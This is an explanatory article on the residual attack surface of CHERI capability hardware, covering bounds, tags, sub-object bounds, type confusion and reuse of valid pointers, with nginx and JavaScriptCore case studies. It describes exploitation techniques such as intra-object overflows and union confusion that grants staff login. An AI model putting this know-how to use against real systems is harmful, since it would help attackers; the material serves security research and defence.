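# Residual attack surface on CHERI capability hardware

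## What the hardware checks and what it trusts

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is an extension to a processor's instruction set that replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address, and a program can read or write wherever it points. A capability contains an address and limits on its use, which the processor checks at every access. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started the project in 2010, hoping to make existing C and C++ software safer without a rewrite. Arm has since built Morello, a prototype based on a cloud-server processor, and Microsoft has designed CHERIoT, a variant for small embedded devices. Much of the research software runs on CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024) report in *CHERI* that they adapted about six million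 lines of desktop code in three staff-months, changing roughly 0.026% of the lines.

RISC-V, an open instruction set, now has a CHERI extension. According to its specification (RISC-V International, 2024), attackers on such a machine are left with "a more limited vocabulary for attacks". The residual attack surface consists of the attacks that are still possible, plus the hardware and software on which CHERI depends.

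### One byte too far

The University of Cambridge's *Exercise an inter-stack-object buffer overflow* shows the basic mechanism with a small C program. The program reserves two 16-byte buffers side by side on the stack, the memory that holds a running function's local variables. It stores "a" in the first byte of the upper buffer, then calls a helper function to write "b" at position 16 of the lower buffer. Valid positions run from 0 to 15, so position 16 is the first byte of the upper buffer.

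On an ordinary RISC-V processor, the write succeeds. The helper adds 16 to the address it received and stores one byte there. The program then prints "b" where it had put "a", with no error message. The same source code compiled for CHERI stops at the store with a bounds fault.

The University of Cambridge's *Answers* to the exercise trace the difference to a single instruction in the calling function. The compiler emits this instruction where the function makes a pointer to the lower buffer. It sets the pointer's length to 16 bytes, and the pointer keeps that length when it is passed to the helper. The helper has four instructions on either machine, none of them a comparison or a branch. On CHERI, the store instruction itself checks the address against the bounds, and the check fails.

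The processor enforced the bounds that the compiler chose. If the compiler had chosen 32 bytes, the processor would have enforced that instead, and the write of "b" would have succeeded.

### The parts of a capability

On a 64-bit machine a capability takes 128 bits, twice the size of a plain pointer. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore et al., 2019) lists its contents as an address, bounds, permissions and an object type. A further bit, the tag, sits outside those 128 bits, where ordinary instructions cannot address it.

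The bounds are the lowest address that the capability may reach (the base) and the address just past the highest one (the top). An access is legal only if the address A of every byte involved satisfies base ≤ A < top. The hardware checks this when the program uses the pointer to access memory, so a program may move a pointer somewhat past the end of an array and back again without a fault, as a lot of C code does. To save space, the bounds use a compressed format similar to floating-point numbers. Small objects get exact bounds, while large ones need alignment and padding.

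The tag marks a capability as valid, and software cannot set it directly. Each aligned 16-byte block of memory has its own tag, and an ordinary write to any byte of the block clears it. An exercise from CTSRD-CHERI, the CHERI project's public code site, damages a pointer in memory and then tries to read through it. The ordinary machine reads a byte from whatever address the damaged pointer now holds. The CHERI machine shows the pointer as invalid and stops with a tag fault when the program tries to use it. An attacker therefore cannot build a working pointer out of numbers, even with every byte correct, because the tag would be missing.

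Permissions limit the kind of access, for instance to reading data, writing data, executing instructions, or loading and storing other capabilities. A program can remove permissions and narrow bounds, but it can never add permissions or widen bounds. An instruction that attempts either yields a capability without a tag or raises an exception. CHERI's designers call this rule monotonicity. All authority therefore descends from a few very broad capabilities that exist when the machine starts. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, the boot loader to the operating system, and the operating system to applications, and each of them can reduce the authority before passing it on.

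A sealed capability keeps its address, bounds and permissions, but software cannot change it or use it to access memory until something with the right authority unseals it. A sentry, short for "sealed entry", is a sealed code pointer. A program can jump to it, which unseals it, but cannot change its address to start a few instructions further on. Sentries work well as return addresses and as entry points between pieces of software that distrust each other. A jump to a sentry, like a hardware exception, is one of the few events that can legitimately change the running code's rights, because the code it enters may hold capabilities that the caller lacks.

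### Three kinds of memory safety and two kinds of code

Memory safety covers several properties. Spatial safety means that a pointer to one object cannot reach memory outside that object, and the overflow above violated it. Temporal safety means that after a program frees an object and reuses its memory, old pointers cannot reach the new contents. Type safety means that a program cannot treat an object as having an incompatible type, for example by reading a number as a pointer.

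Bounds address spatial safety directly. Temporal safety also needs software to perform revocation, which sweeps through memory and invalidates capabilities to freed objects. CHERI does not aim to provide general type safety. C programs routinely convert between unrelated pointer types, and Watson and colleagues judged that restricting those conversions would break too much existing code. They accept that some vulnerabilities remain as a result, such as confusion about which arguments a function pointer expects. The hardware does distinguish pointers from integers, and executable pointers from other pointers.

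How much protection a program gets depends on how the developer compiles it. In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those the programmer doesn't write, such as return addresses and the entries in the tables that link a program to its libraries. In hybrid code, only the pointers that the programmer has annotated are capabilities. The rest are plain integers, which the processor checks against one shared capability, the default data capability. That capability may cover a great deal of memory, so two programs running on CHERI hardware can have very different levels of protection.

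### The trusted computing base

A trusted computing base is the set of components that must be correct for a protection to hold. Gutstein (2022), in *Memory safety with CHERI capabilities*, identifies this set for CheriABI, the environment in which CheriBSD runs pure-capability processes. The set consists of the processor and four software components.

The compiler must use capability instructions for every memory access and set the right bounds on stack objects. It also records the location and size of each global variable. The kernel gives a new process its initial capabilities, sets the default data capability to null so that code cannot use plain integers as addresses to access memory, and checks the capabilities that the process passes in system calls. The heap allocator has authority over the whole heap and must narrow each pointer's bounds to its allocation before returning it. The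 runtime linker, which loads libraries when a program starts, creates capabilities for global variables from the compiler's records. It must do this at every start because a file on disk cannot contain a valid tag.

An error in any of these can produce a capability that is broader than it should be, and the processor will accept it. A crowd-sourced attack exercise sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA found two vulnerabilities in the trusted software, which Watson and colleagues say a production system will have to avoid. Trusting the processor also means trusting the physical device. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) reports that a single well-aimed bit flip in an emulated processor was enough to undo spatial or temporal safety.

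The assurance for the processor's design goes beyond testing. A team from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that Morello's instruction set satisfies reachable capability monotonicity. Roughly, this means that no code can obtain capabilities beyond those reachable from its starting state, up to the point where control passes to another protection domain. Arm's specification of the instruction set ran to 62,000 lines, and the work exposed three errors in it that would have broken the property. Arm fixed all three before manufacture. The team describes the proof's limits on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The theorem covers the instruction set but not the circuits that implement it. It does not cover timing or power consumption, so it cannot rule out side channels, which are leaks through such physical effects. It treats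 execution as a single sequence, without interactions between cores. It also assumes that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stays fixed, that no external debugger is active, and that certain privileged instructions for creating capabilities are off. Errors in circuit design have already been found in a much smaller processor. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) checked the hardware design of a core with a three-stage pipeline and no branch predictor against its specification. They found around 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity.

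### Two attackers

What an attacker can do also depends on where the attacker begins, and Gutstein defines two starting points.

One attacker controls only the input to a non-malicious program that may have bugs. This input could be an image file the program opens, a web page it renders or messages it receives from another process. A process that attacks the kernel through system calls also fits this model. The attacker wants to run code or read secrets. The model excludes control over a trusted channel, such as a debugging interface, because that channel already grants the privilege the attacker seeks.

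The other attacker already runs arbitrary code inside one library of a process and wants to reach a more privileged library in the same process. On a conventional machine the attacker can already do this, because all the libraries share one address space and any code can access any of it. Under CheriABI a library holds capabilities to its own code, the global variables it uses, and the functions it links to elsewhere. Those functions are protected by sentries, so the attacker can call them with any arguments, including any capability within reach, but cannot jump into the middle of them. The attacker therefore cannot directly access an encryption key in a separate library.

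An input attacker who manages to run code becomes an attacker inside a library. Watson and colleagues describe this as a move from the "imperfect programmer" to the "malicious programmer", and the second is much harder to defend against. Under the default scheme, all functions in a library share one table of capabilities, so a bug in any of them exposes everything the library holds. Gutstein also has to exclude attackers who control a library containing part of the trusted computing base, or who can make system calls such as exec(), which replaces the running program. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) likewise assumes malicious code in a library and excludes direct system calls. Its attacks still include an exploit of the dynamic linker, which hands out the capabilities that the isolation depends on.

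### The memory-operations framework

Gutstein developed the memory-operations framework to compare defences. It describes each defence by its trusted computing base, its threat model and its memory protections (the bugs and attack steps it makes impossible).

An attack on memory begins with a bug that violates spatial, temporal or type safety. The attacker then uses the bug to perform one or more of the framework's eight memory operations: reading or writing code, data, code pointers or data pointers. In the oldest attack of this sort, the bug is spatial: an overlong string overruns a buffer on the stack. The attacker uses it to write code into the buffer and to overwrite the function's return address with a code pointer, so that the processor jumps to the new code. A defence that blocks the bug or either of the two writes stops this attack.

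Gutstein found that, of the three classes of bug, CheriABI as first published blocks spatial bugs but leaves temporal and type bugs open. It blocks three of the eight operations, all of them writes. An attacker cannot inject code, code pointers or data pointers, because permissions stop injected code from running and tags stop injected pointers from working. An attacker with a suitable bug can still perform the other five operations, which are writing plain data and reading code, data, code pointers and data pointers.

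Open reads matter because an attacker who cannot forge a pointer may still find a genuine one, copy it elsewhere and narrow it. Gutstein calls this valid capability misappropriation; a plainer name is valid-capability reuse. Sentries resist it somewhat better than data pointers do because nobody can alter them, but an attacker can still move them.

In this result, "spatial" refers to whole objects. Keeping a pointer inside one field of a structure requires sub-object bounds, a compiler option that is off by default. Support for temporal safety has changed since 2022. Watson and colleagues report that CheriBSD 23.11 provides temporal safety for ordinary programs, though revocation does not cover the stack, and that its kernel has spatial but not temporal safety.

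### Blocking a bug and blocking a technique

The framework distinguishes defences that make a class of bug unexploitable from those that remove one technique for exploiting it. This distinction matters for every claim about CHERI. In the first case, the flaw stays in the source code, but triggering it only causes a fault. In the second, the bug still works, and the attacker has to look for another use for it.

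CTSRD-CHERI's *Corrupt a control-flow pointer using a subobject buffer overflow* shows the weaker outcome. A structure holds an array of 30 integers followed by a function pointer, and the program writes past the end of the array. Without sub-object bounds, the processor allows the overflow because it stays within the structure. The write overwrites the function pointer and clears its tag, so the program can no longer jump through it, and the attacker loses the most direct route to taking control. But if a plain number had followed the array, the program would have carried on with the attacker's value.

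Bounds and tag checks can both catch the same attack. Hinterdorfer, Schlägl and Große (2026), in *Distinguishing Exploit Failure from Effective CHERI Protection on RISC-V*, ran a classic return-address overflow on a simulated processor that logged CHERI violations without acting on them. The log showed a bounds violation during the overflow and a tag violation when the function returned, so either check would have been enough. They also found that the original exploit would have failed without any protection, because capabilities are larger than plain pointers and the return address had moved by eight bytes, so the attack missed it. They had to correct the exploit for the new layout to make the test fair. A report that an attack "fails on CHERI" is therefore weak evidence of protection until someone has shown that the attack would have worked without CHERI's checks.

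The headline figures depend a good deal on what is counted. Gutstein analysed eleven exploits of Apple's iOS, most of them from chains that attackers used against iPhones between 2016 and 2019, and found that CheriABI would have stopped all eleven if it had protected the targeted software. But it would have made the initial bug unexploitable in only four. Two more began with a different kind of bug and then relied on a spatial violation, which CheriABI would have caught. The remaining five would have failed because they needed to inject a data pointer.

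This analysis was done retrospectively and on paper, and it covers attackers who had no reason to plan for CHERI. Gutstein expects that attackers who could not inject pointers would look for other ways to use the same bugs, such as corrupting only data. Six of the seven exploits that did not begin with a spatial bug involved temporal safety, and three of those six were in the kernel, where CheriBSD 23.11 still has no temporal protection.

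## Overflows that stay inside a pointer's bounds

The processor enforces whatever bounds software has set on a pointer, so if those bounds are wider than the intended object, an overflow that stays within them succeeds. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Bounds*, a page of the project's programming guide, pointers in pure-capability code normally get the bounds of the whole memory allocation, which can be larger than the object in it. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *Explore Subobject Bounds*, a program puts a 768-byte structure in a 1,024-byte allocation, and a pointer to the structure can reach all 1,024 bytes.

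The same thing happens between the fields of a structure. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, gives a demonstration program in *Answers - Explore Subobject Bounds*, where a structure contains a 128-byte buffer followed by a four-byte integer. The loop that fills the buffer runs once too often because it tests for "less than or equal" instead of "less than". The pointer to the buffer has bounds of 132 bytes, the size of the whole structure, so the extra write changes the integer from "c" to "b" on CHERI, just as it does on a conventional processor.

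### A cookie that overruns its field

The web server nginx is a more realistic case. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a contest for automated systems that find and fix bugs, and its organisers planted vulnerabilities in nginx. The security blogger roundofthree ported this version to CHERI and ran it under CheriBSD on a Morello machine. The vulnerability labelled CPV15 is an overflow within a single structure.

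nginx can recognise returning visitors by an identifier in a cookie. It decodes the cookie's text from base64, an encoding of bytes as printable characters, and writes the result into a 16-byte field called `uid_got`. With CPV15, nothing stops a longer value from running past the end of that field. The contest's official test input decodes to 48 bytes, and roundofthree also tried one that decodes to 96. On CHERI the structure is 80 bytes long, and in the default build the pointer that nginx writes through has the bounds of the whole structure.

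| Bytes | Field | After the 48-byte input | After the 96-byte input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | `uid_got`, the identifier received | filled as intended | filled as intended |
| 16–31 | `uid_set`, a second identifier | overwritten | overwritten |
| 32–39 | `cookie.len`, the length of the cookie text | overwritten | overwritten |
| 40–47 | unused padding | overwritten | overwritten |
| 48–63 | `cookie.data`, a pointer to the cookie text | intact | overwritten, tag cleared |
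| 64–79 | `reset`, another pointer | intact | overwritten, tag cleared |

On an ordinary 64-bit machine, pointers take eight bytes and the structure needs no padding, so the 48-byte input ends exactly at the end of `cookie.data`, and nginx crashes when it uses the corrupted pointer. On CHERI, a capability must start at a multiple of 16 bytes, so there is padding before the pointer, and the same input ends inside that padding. nginx kept running without a fault, with a second identifier and a length that the attacker had chosen. The 96-byte input caused a fault only when it reached the end of the structure, after overwriting every field.

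Overwriting `cookie.data` clears its tag and makes the pointer unusable, but a length is an ordinary number with no tag, so nothing marks it as altered.

CHERI still limits what a false length can do, because the pointer to the cookie text has its own bounds, which spanned 1,024 bytes in roundofthree's run. Code that trusted the false length could read past the end of the text, but not past those bounds. roundofthree reports the corruption but no exploit built on it.

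roundofthree then compiled nginx again with sub-object bounds. The pointer's range shrank from 80 bytes to 16, and the official input caused a fault at the seventeenth byte. The second identifier still contained only zeros, and the length still had its correct value of 64.

CHERI trapped CPV15 with the longer input and in the build with sub-object bounds. With the official input and the default build, the server kept running on corrupted data, although the write-up's summary table lists CPV15 among the bugs that CHERI traps.

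Attackers have used overflows of this kind mostly to inject pointers. Richardson (2020), in *Complete spatial safety for C and C++ using CHERI capabilities*, cites as an example a 2008 exploit against Linux's vmsplice() system call. The exploit overflowed an array nested in a kernel structure, which made the kernel call a function pointer the attacker had chosen. CHERI's tags prevent this pointer injection. Richardson expects attackers on CHERI to target the plain data in neighbouring fields instead, for example to put a program into a state it should never enter.

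### Narrowing a pointer to one field

Richardson also built CheriSH (CHERI sub-object hardening), the compiler support for sub-object bounds. When a program takes the address of a field, the compiler adds an instruction that narrows the new pointer to that field. It does the same when code passes an embedded array to a function, looks up an element in a fixed-size array, or creates a C++ reference. Memory accesses need no new checks because the processor already checks every one. No code can widen a capability, so the narrow bounds still apply when the program passes the pointer to a library built without CheriSH.

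On a set of standard benchmarks, programs with CheriSH ran 0.3% slower on average than other pure-capability programs, and 4.3% slower in the worst case. Sub-object bounds are off by default for compatibility rather than speed, because some C code deliberately uses a pointer to one field to reach the rest of the structure.

The best-known example is a pattern that Linux programmers call `container_of`. A generic linked list has to work with any type of object, so each object includes a small field with links to the previous and next entries. To get from this field to the object containing it, the code subtracts the field's offset within the object from the field's address. With sub-object bounds, the resulting pointer lies outside its own bounds, and using it causes a fault.

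Variable-length arrays in structures can also cause faults. FreeBSD's structure for a directory entry declares a file name of the maximum length, but most names are much shorter, and the system packs the entries tightly. When a program takes the address of the last name in a buffer, the compiled code tries to set bounds for the full declared length, which causes a fault if the buffer has fewer bytes left. C has had a notation for such fields since 1999, the flexible array member, and the compiler handles it correctly by extending the bounds to the end of the allocation, but a lot of older code doesn't use it.

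Richardson found other similar patterns. FreeBSD's network configuration client computed a checksum over two adjacent address fields by passing a pointer to the first and a length that covered both. Several C libraries imitate inheritance by placing a general structure at the start of a more specific one, then converting a pointer to the general structure into a pointer to the specific one.

Developers can deal with all of these by annotating a field, a type or a single expression so that the compiler does not narrow its bounds. For `container_of`, Richardson had to annotate six files in CheriBSD's userspace and about 22 in its kernel, but did not test every driver. The system then booted with sub-object bounds, and 5,371 of 6,226 FreeBSD tests passed, compared with 5,373 without them. But an annotation that turns narrowing off restores the wide bounds, so an overflow through that field can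 reach its neighbours again. A milder annotation for variable-length arrays keeps the lower bound at the start of the array and extends only the upper one.

The compiler offers six levels of strictness:

- *Conservative*, the default, gives every pointer the bounds of the entire object.
- *References-only* narrows C++ references as well.
- *Subobject-safe* narrows pointers to fields. A pointer to an array element can still reach the whole array, and a pointer to one member of a union (a set of alternative fields that share the same memory) can reach the whole union.
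- *Aggressive* also narrows pointers to union members, and to single array elements when the program computes the index as it runs.
- *Very-aggressive* extends this to elements with a fixed index.
- *Everywhere-unsafe* narrows bounds wherever it can, unless an annotation forbids it.

Richardson recommends the subobject-safe mode, which stops overflows from one field into another and still accepts most existing code. An early version of CheriSH narrowed pointers to single array elements by default, but this broke too many programs. The system shell, for instance, stores a series of strings in one array and needs a pointer to the start of a string to cover all its characters.

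The default varies across CHERI software. *Case Study* (2023), on porting Linux to CHERI, notes that CheriBSD's pure-capability kernel already enforces sub-object bounds, while the Linux port does not. CTSRD-CHERI's *Opportunistic subobject bounds* reports that the project is considering enabling a subset of these checks by default, because the security benefit is measurable and adoption is fairly easy.

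### When the format has to round

The guide calls sub-object bounds "opportunistic" because the processor cannot always represent the bounds the compiler requests. A capability has too few bits to hold two full addresses in addition to its own. CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI capabilities* explains that a pointer usually lies inside or close to its allocation, so its address already contains much of the information in the bounds, and the compressed format takes advantage of this overlap.

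On 64-bit CHERI-RISC-V, bounds are exact for objects of up to 4 KiB. For longer objects, both ends must fall on multiples of 2^(E+3) bytes. CTSRD-CHERI's *Bounds alignment due to compression* defines E as 52 minus the number of leading zeros in the top 52 bits of the length, when the length is written as a 65-bit binary number.

An object of 1 MiB plus one byte is 1,048,577 bytes long. The highest 1 bit in that length stands for 2^20 and has 44 zeros in front of it, so E is 52 − 44 = 8. Both ends of the bounds must therefore fall on a multiple of 2^11, or 2,048 bytes. The shortest length the format can express that covers the object is 1,050,624 bytes, so the pointer can reach 2,047 bytes past its end.

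This rounding is normally harmless because the memory allocator accounts for it. CHERI has instructions that return the rounded length and required alignment for any object. An allocator can use them to start the object on a suitable boundary and leave the extra bytes at the end empty. An overflow into those bytes then hits memory that nothing else uses. The blogger mohakchugh, in *Fitting 192 Bits of Bounds Into 128*, says this padding takes up at most 0.39% of memory.

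Fields inside a structure don't get this treatment, because the compiler doesn't move them apart to make room. Suppose a structure begins with a 16-byte header, followed by a buffer of exactly 1 MiB. The rule again requires bounds at multiples of 2,048, but the buffer starts at byte 16. The lower bound therefore rounds down to the start of the structure, and a pointer to the buffer also covers the header. Code that writes before the start of the buffer can overwrite the header even with sub-object bounds on.

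Richardson decided against padding every structure automatically because it could make some structures much larger and would change their layout even in programs that never take the address of the affected field. Most fields are also smaller than 4 KiB and get exact bounds without padding. Developers can avoid the problem by allocating a large buffer separately and keeping only a pointer to it in the structure. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Bounds imprecision, sub-object bounds, and custom allocators*, researchers are working on a stricter mode that adds padding where necessary and stops the program if the bounds still aren't exact. Early experiments with the CheriBSD kernel suggest that this is feasible with modest changes, though variable-length arrays are again the main difficulty.

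### Memory pools

Many programs manage part of their own memory, usually for speed. nginx, for example, obtains large blocks from the system allocator, which sets bounds on each block, and then makes many small allocations inside a block. If nginx's own code doesn't set new bounds for each allocation, every object's pointer can reach the whole block, and an overflow from one object into the next will succeed. Sub-object bounds don't prevent this, because they apply to fields that the compiler can see in a type, and the program divides up the pool at run time.

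The CHERI port therefore had to change the pool allocator to narrow each pointer to the size of the request. Without this change, roundofthree explains, nginx would have had spatial safety only between whole memory mappings. With the narrower pointers, nginx's growable arrays can no longer expand into the free memory after them when they fill up, because no code can widen a pointer. The port always allocates a new, larger array instead.

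The narrower pointers then exposed a bug that was not on the contest's published list. The organisers had added support for an HTTP header called Prefer but forgot to count it when sizing the response header buffer. In roundofthree's test, the buffer was 250 bytes. A seven-character value fitted, but an eight-character one caused a bounds fault on the first byte past the end. With pool-wide bounds, that byte could have landed in another object without a fault.

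Bounds that are too wide never make a correct program fail, so a developer can port an application, pass all its tests and never notice that its allocator offers no protection between objects. The number of lines changed in a port doesn't show whether the bounds are tight enough either, because it mainly reflects the work of making the program run. Richardson's team, for example, changed 145 of about 132,000 lines in their own nginx port.

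The same problem can arise without a full allocator, in programs that make a single allocation and divide it by hand, for example between an array and a structure that refers to it. CTSRD-CHERI advises developers to allocate the two separately, because they would otherwise have to set the bounds themselves and place each part where the capability format can represent its bounds exactly.

### How common these overflows are

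Nobody seems to have a good count of overflows within an object. roundofthree says they seem rare and attributes the same view to Apple's security researchers, but gives no figure. One of the 14 nginx vulnerabilities that the contest had released was of this kind, but the organisers planted those bugs, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common such overflows are in ordinary software.

Richardson's results point in both directions. Running CheriBSD with sub-object bounds exposed several real errors:

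- The memory allocator jemalloc and the archive library libarchive each read one element past the end of an array, which was harmless in both cases.
- The text-processing tool awk wrote two elements past the end of a two-dimensional array, which Richardson considered potentially exploitable.
- Two parts of the system disagreed about the layout of a structure used for C++ exceptions, so one of them overwrote the field that followed it.
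- A CheriBSD test program copied too many bytes into an object. Because the object had a full 4,096-byte page to itself, the default bounds didn't catch the mistake.

These are few for an entire operating system, and some initial fuzzing (testing with many generated inputs) found only overflows between separate objects. Richardson thought fuzzing could find many more overflows within objects if it concentrated on libraries with buffers inside structures.

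There is some evidence from Linux that the problem is more common. In *fortify*, the message accompanying a kernel change, the kernel developer Kees Cook describes a new check on memcpy(), the standard function for copying memory. The check compares the size of a copy with the size of the destination field, when the compiler knows that size. Cook writes that it would have caught every memcpy() write overflow identified in the kernel over at least the previous three years. But the check also catches copies that run past the end of the whole structure, which CHERI stops by default. His claim therefore shows that overflows often start in a field, but not how many stay within the structure.

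Low counts may also partly reflect the tools used to find bugs. AddressSanitizer, a widely used bug detector, places forbidden zones between objects but normally not between the fields of one object. It detects an overflow like CPV15 only if the input is long enough to break something else, such as a pointer. Standard test collections have a similar gap. Richardson had planned to evaluate CheriSH on Juliet, a large collection, but ordinary pure-capability code already caught all of Juliet's buffer overflows, so the collection could not show any benefit from CheriSH. In a smaller collection of 291 programs, 12 contained overflows within an object. The default bounds missed all 12 when the program wrote one byte too far, and sub-object bounds caught every one.

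## Type confusion and the reuse of valid pointers

Exact bounds limit the memory a pointer can reach, but a program can still treat memory that holds one kind of object as if it held another, which is called type confusion. CHERI stops the variants that attackers have used most, in which a program uses a number as a pointer or data as code, but it does not stop a program from using a pointer to one structure as a pointer to a different one.

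### Two structures and a union

Suppose a server keeps a record for each person who logs in. Guests and staff need different fields, so the programmer defines two structures and a union that gives both the same memory:

```c
struct guest { long visits; char nickname[24];      char *greeting; };
struct staff { long level;  void (*on_login)(void); char *password; };
union record { struct guest g; struct staff s; };
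```

A separate flag tells the program which structure a record holds. A bug sets the flag wrongly, and the program handles a guest's record as a staff record. On a 64-bit CHERI machine both structures take up 48 bytes, with the fields lined up as follows:

| Bytes | As a guest | As staff | Result of the mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `visits` | `level` | no fault: nine visits become access level 9 |
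| 8–15 | `nickname`, first 8 characters | unused padding | none |
| 16–31 | `nickname`, last 16 characters | `on_login` | tag fault when the program calls the function |
| 32–47 | `greeting` | `password` | no fault: the guest's own greeting becomes the password |

On a conventional machine, the server would jump to an address that the guest chose as part of the nickname. On CHERI, the call fails because the nickname has no tag. But the greeting is a genuine pointer to text, with a valid tag and correct bounds, so it passes every hardware check when the server reads it as the password. A guest who knows the greeting can then log in as staff, provided the server checks the password before it calls `on_login`. If the server instead mistook a staff member for a guest, it would print the staff member's password as the greeting.

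CHERI's bounds and revocation make it harder for two separate objects to share memory by accident, but a union's members share memory by design, within one allocation. CTSRD-CHERI's *Unions*, a page of the project's programming guide, therefore describes CHERI's protection here as mitigating attack techniques without removing the vulnerability. It advises developers to avoid unions where saving memory is not important.

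Confusion between integers and pointers also occurs in well-tested software. Gutstein ported JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser, to CHERI and found that two operations in its interpreter treated some integers as pointers because they checked only part of the value. The tests had run without a fault on ordinary 64-bit Arm, but on Morello the processor stopped the program when the program tried to use one of those integers to access memory.

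### Why the hardware does not check structure types

According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Integer-pointer safety vs. pointer type safety*, CHERI-aware kernels and runtime linkers never create code pointers that allow writing or data pointers that allow execution. But an ordinary capability does not record whether it points to a `struct guest` or a `struct staff`.

The object type field is meant to match a sealed capability with the authority that can unseal it. The CHERI project's researchers have also tried using it to enforce C and C++ types, but have not found a design that stops enough bugs without breaking the many C programs that convert freely between types. C++ has precise rules for conversions between related classes, but an object can legitimately count as a member of its own class and of every class it inherits from, which a flat set of type numbers doesn't capture.

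### A wrong user ID in the kernel

*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* describes a type confusion in Linux that never causes an invalid memory access. The vulnerability, CVE-2023-1076, is in the tap driver, which provides virtual network interfaces. The driver calls a kernel function to initialise a socket, the kernel's record of a network connection. This function assumes that the socket is a field of a particular larger structure, and uses the `container_of` pattern to get from the socket to that structure. But the tap driver passes it a socket that is not part of that structure, so the function reads the owner's user ID from the wrong place and can give the socket the wrong user ID.

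The result is an access-control error that CHERI doesn't prevent. Li and colleagues add that CHERI wouldn't prevent the more general version of this bug either. Code that uses `container_of` needs a pointer whose bounds cover the containing object, so a program with a type confusion bug can read the rest of that object.

CHERI can catch type confusion when the two structures differ in size. In CVE-2025-0373, FreeBSD's ext2 file system code treats a structure as one that is larger on 64-bit machines, and so writes past the end of the smaller structure. If the pointer's bounds stop there, the processor blocks the write. In the example with guests and staff, the two structures are the same size, so bounds do not help.

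### What an attacker can do with genuine pointers

An attacker who can't forge pointers can still misuse the ones that already exist. Gutstein's analysis and the kernel study between them describe four things that valid-capability reuse makes possible:

- *Copy.* The attacker gets the program to move a genuine pointer to a place where other code will use it. The copy has to preserve the tag, so it must move whole capabilities and not individual bytes. The standard functions memcpy() and memmove() do this.
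- *Shrink.* The attacker narrows a data pointer's bounds, removes some of its permissions or moves its address within the bounds. Sentries don't allow this.
- *Swap.* The attacker replaces one pointer with another of the same kind. Nobody can alter a sealed return address, but Li and colleagues point out that a tag-preserving copy can put a different sealed return address in its place.
- *Destroy.* The attacker overwrites a pointer with ordinary data. This usually leads to a crash, but a null pointer is just an untagged value, so an attacker can write one directly. A program that takes null to mean "no restriction set" would then drop the restriction.

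An attacker who controls only a program's input must rely on the program's existing code to perform these operations, but one who already runs code in a library can perform them directly. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* demonstrates how such code can collect pointers left behind in memory and follow them to other pointers.

It therefore matters which copying functions preserve tags. The developers bringing CHERI support into the main version of FreeBSD want programmers to state whether a copy should preserve capabilities. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) lists a new function, memcpy_data(), that copies without preserving capabilities, while memcpy() continues to preserve them. The kernel's ordinary functions for copying to and from user programs drop capabilities, so code that needs to pass a pointer has to call a separate version that keeps them.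 These changes were under review in mid-2026. Developers will still have to choose the right function at each call.

Such rules don't help when the kernel accepts a structure it should have rejected. In CVE-2020-7452, a FreeBSD network driver treats a user-supplied pointer as a pointer to one of its own structures, then uses the function pointers in it. Li and colleagues class this as a control-flow attack that CHERI cannot stop. The attacker would still need function pointers with valid tags, which can't be made from numbers, but a user process already has valid pointers to its own code.

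### Attacks that change only data

An attacker can also leave pointers alone and alter the numbers a program bases its decisions on, such as an access level, a user ID or a length. The program then carries out the attack with pointers it legitimately holds. Data-oriented programming is a more elaborate version in which the attacker chains together many of the program's ordinary operations by controlling their data.

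CHERI makes exploitation harder by limiting the memory each step can reach. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, a 2021 conference talk by Microsoft security engineers Joly and Amar, describes the usual course of an exploit. The attacker uses a bug to corrupt a structure, then uses that structure to read and write memory anywhere, at which point the attack has effectively succeeded. On CHERI, access to all memory would require a capability that spans the whole address space, which an allocator has no need to return. The attacker has to find something valuable that the vulnerable code can already reach, so the attack depends much more on the individual program.

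CHERI also makes leaked addresses less useful to attackers, though leaked passwords, keys and other secrets are as useful as ever. Many attacks on conventional machines begin by discovering where code and data are, because operating systems place them at random addresses. *CHERI under Fault Injection* notes that code can read a capability's address as plain data even if its tag is missing, but this is of little use to an attacker who can't turn the address back into a pointer.

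### Microsoft's experiments

Microsoft's Security Response Center tested how far attackers could get despite CHERI's protections. Its 2020 paper, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* by Joly, ElSherei and Amar, assessed every memory-safety vulnerability the company received in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, by Gao and Melham, breaks Microsoft's results down into 31% stopped automatically and up to 67% with more advanced features, so more than half of that 67% depends on additions to basic CHERI. The Microsoft team identified type safety and temporal safety as the areas needing more work.

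The team also wrote exploits for JavaScriptCore running on CHERI, and the 2021 talk presents two of them.

The first attack used a known bug in JavaScriptCore's just-in-time compiler, which translates scripts into machine code as they run. Under certain conditions, the compiled code read a stack slot that it had never filled. CHERI does not prevent such reads, as *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out. The attacker could arrange for an earlier function call to leave a valid pointer in that slot. The compiled code treated the object at that pointer as a larger type than it was, and read a field past the object's end.

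The bounds check did not stop that read because JavaScriptCore's own heap allocator at the time gave each pointer the bounds of the surrounding 16 KB block, and the read stayed inside that block. According to Joly and Amar, the technique worked on Morello just as it did on iOS. It could leak an identifier that JavaScriptCore uses to mark an object's layout. This identifier is a plain number, so an attacker who knows it can write it into a fake object.

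A development branch of the port already had tighter bounds by the time of the talk. Gutstein calls the change surprisingly simple, since it added one line in each of the three places where the allocator returns memory, plus some bookkeeping for code that needs to find the start of a block. With tighter bounds, a read past the end of the object causes a fault. The type confusion would remain, so misreading a field within the smaller object would still go unnoticed. The port also has to turn off JavaScriptCore's randomisation of layout identifiers, because the randomisation works by scrambling pointers. Gutstein considers this a small loss because attackers could already bypass it easily.

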